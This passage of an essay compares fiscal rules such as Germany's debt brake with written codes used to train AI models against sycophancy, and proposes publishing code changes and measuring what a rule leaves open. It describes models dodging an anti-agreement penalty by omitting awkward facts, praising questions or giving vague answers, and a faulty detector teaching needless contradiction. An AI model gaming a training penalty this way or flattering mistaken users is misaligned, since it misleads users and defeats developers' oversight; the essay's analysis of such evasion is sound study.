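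A code like this ranks priorities instead of setting a numerical limit. Eurostat can calculate whether a deficit exceeds 3 per cent, but whether an answer is too comforting is a matter of judgement. The ban on workarounds addresses evasion directly, which fiscal rules seldom do. Someone still has to recognise a workaround, though, and the hardest to spot will be those that look like ordinary ways of doing the task.

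Who interprets a rule therefore matters as much as how it is worded. An AI model that applies written principles during training may interpret them differently than their writers intended, as seems to have happened when Gemma applied Anthropic's principles against sycophancy.

A company can usually amend its own code whenever it likes. Germany's constitution limits government borrowing, and changing that limit takes a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament. In March 2025 the two houses loosened it, mainly to pay for defence and infrastructure, after a public argument and recorded votes. A company could copy part of this process by publishing each change to its code, with reasons, some time before using the new version in training. It could still change the code, but it could no longer do so quietly in the week before a launch.

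### Measuring what a rule leaves open

Anyone who introduces a rule should also measure the behaviour it does not cover. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found the early rush and the extra small purchases because they counted every kind of contract before, during and after the ban. If they had counted only direct contracts during the ban, they would have seen little except a 95 per cent fall.

A developer that penalises agreement with false claims could do the same. Before training, it could list other ways a model might please a mistaken user, such as leaving out awkward facts, praising the question or giving an answer too vague to be wrong. It could then measure each one before and after training, with people or a detector that had no role in the training. If agreement fell and vagueness rose by as much, the penalty would have achieved little.

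The list should include harms as well as evasions. A faulty detector may penalise a model for agreeing with users who are right, and training would then teach it to contradict them. To find out, the developer would have to test the model on true claims, because every extra contradiction would count as an improvement in a test that used only false ones.
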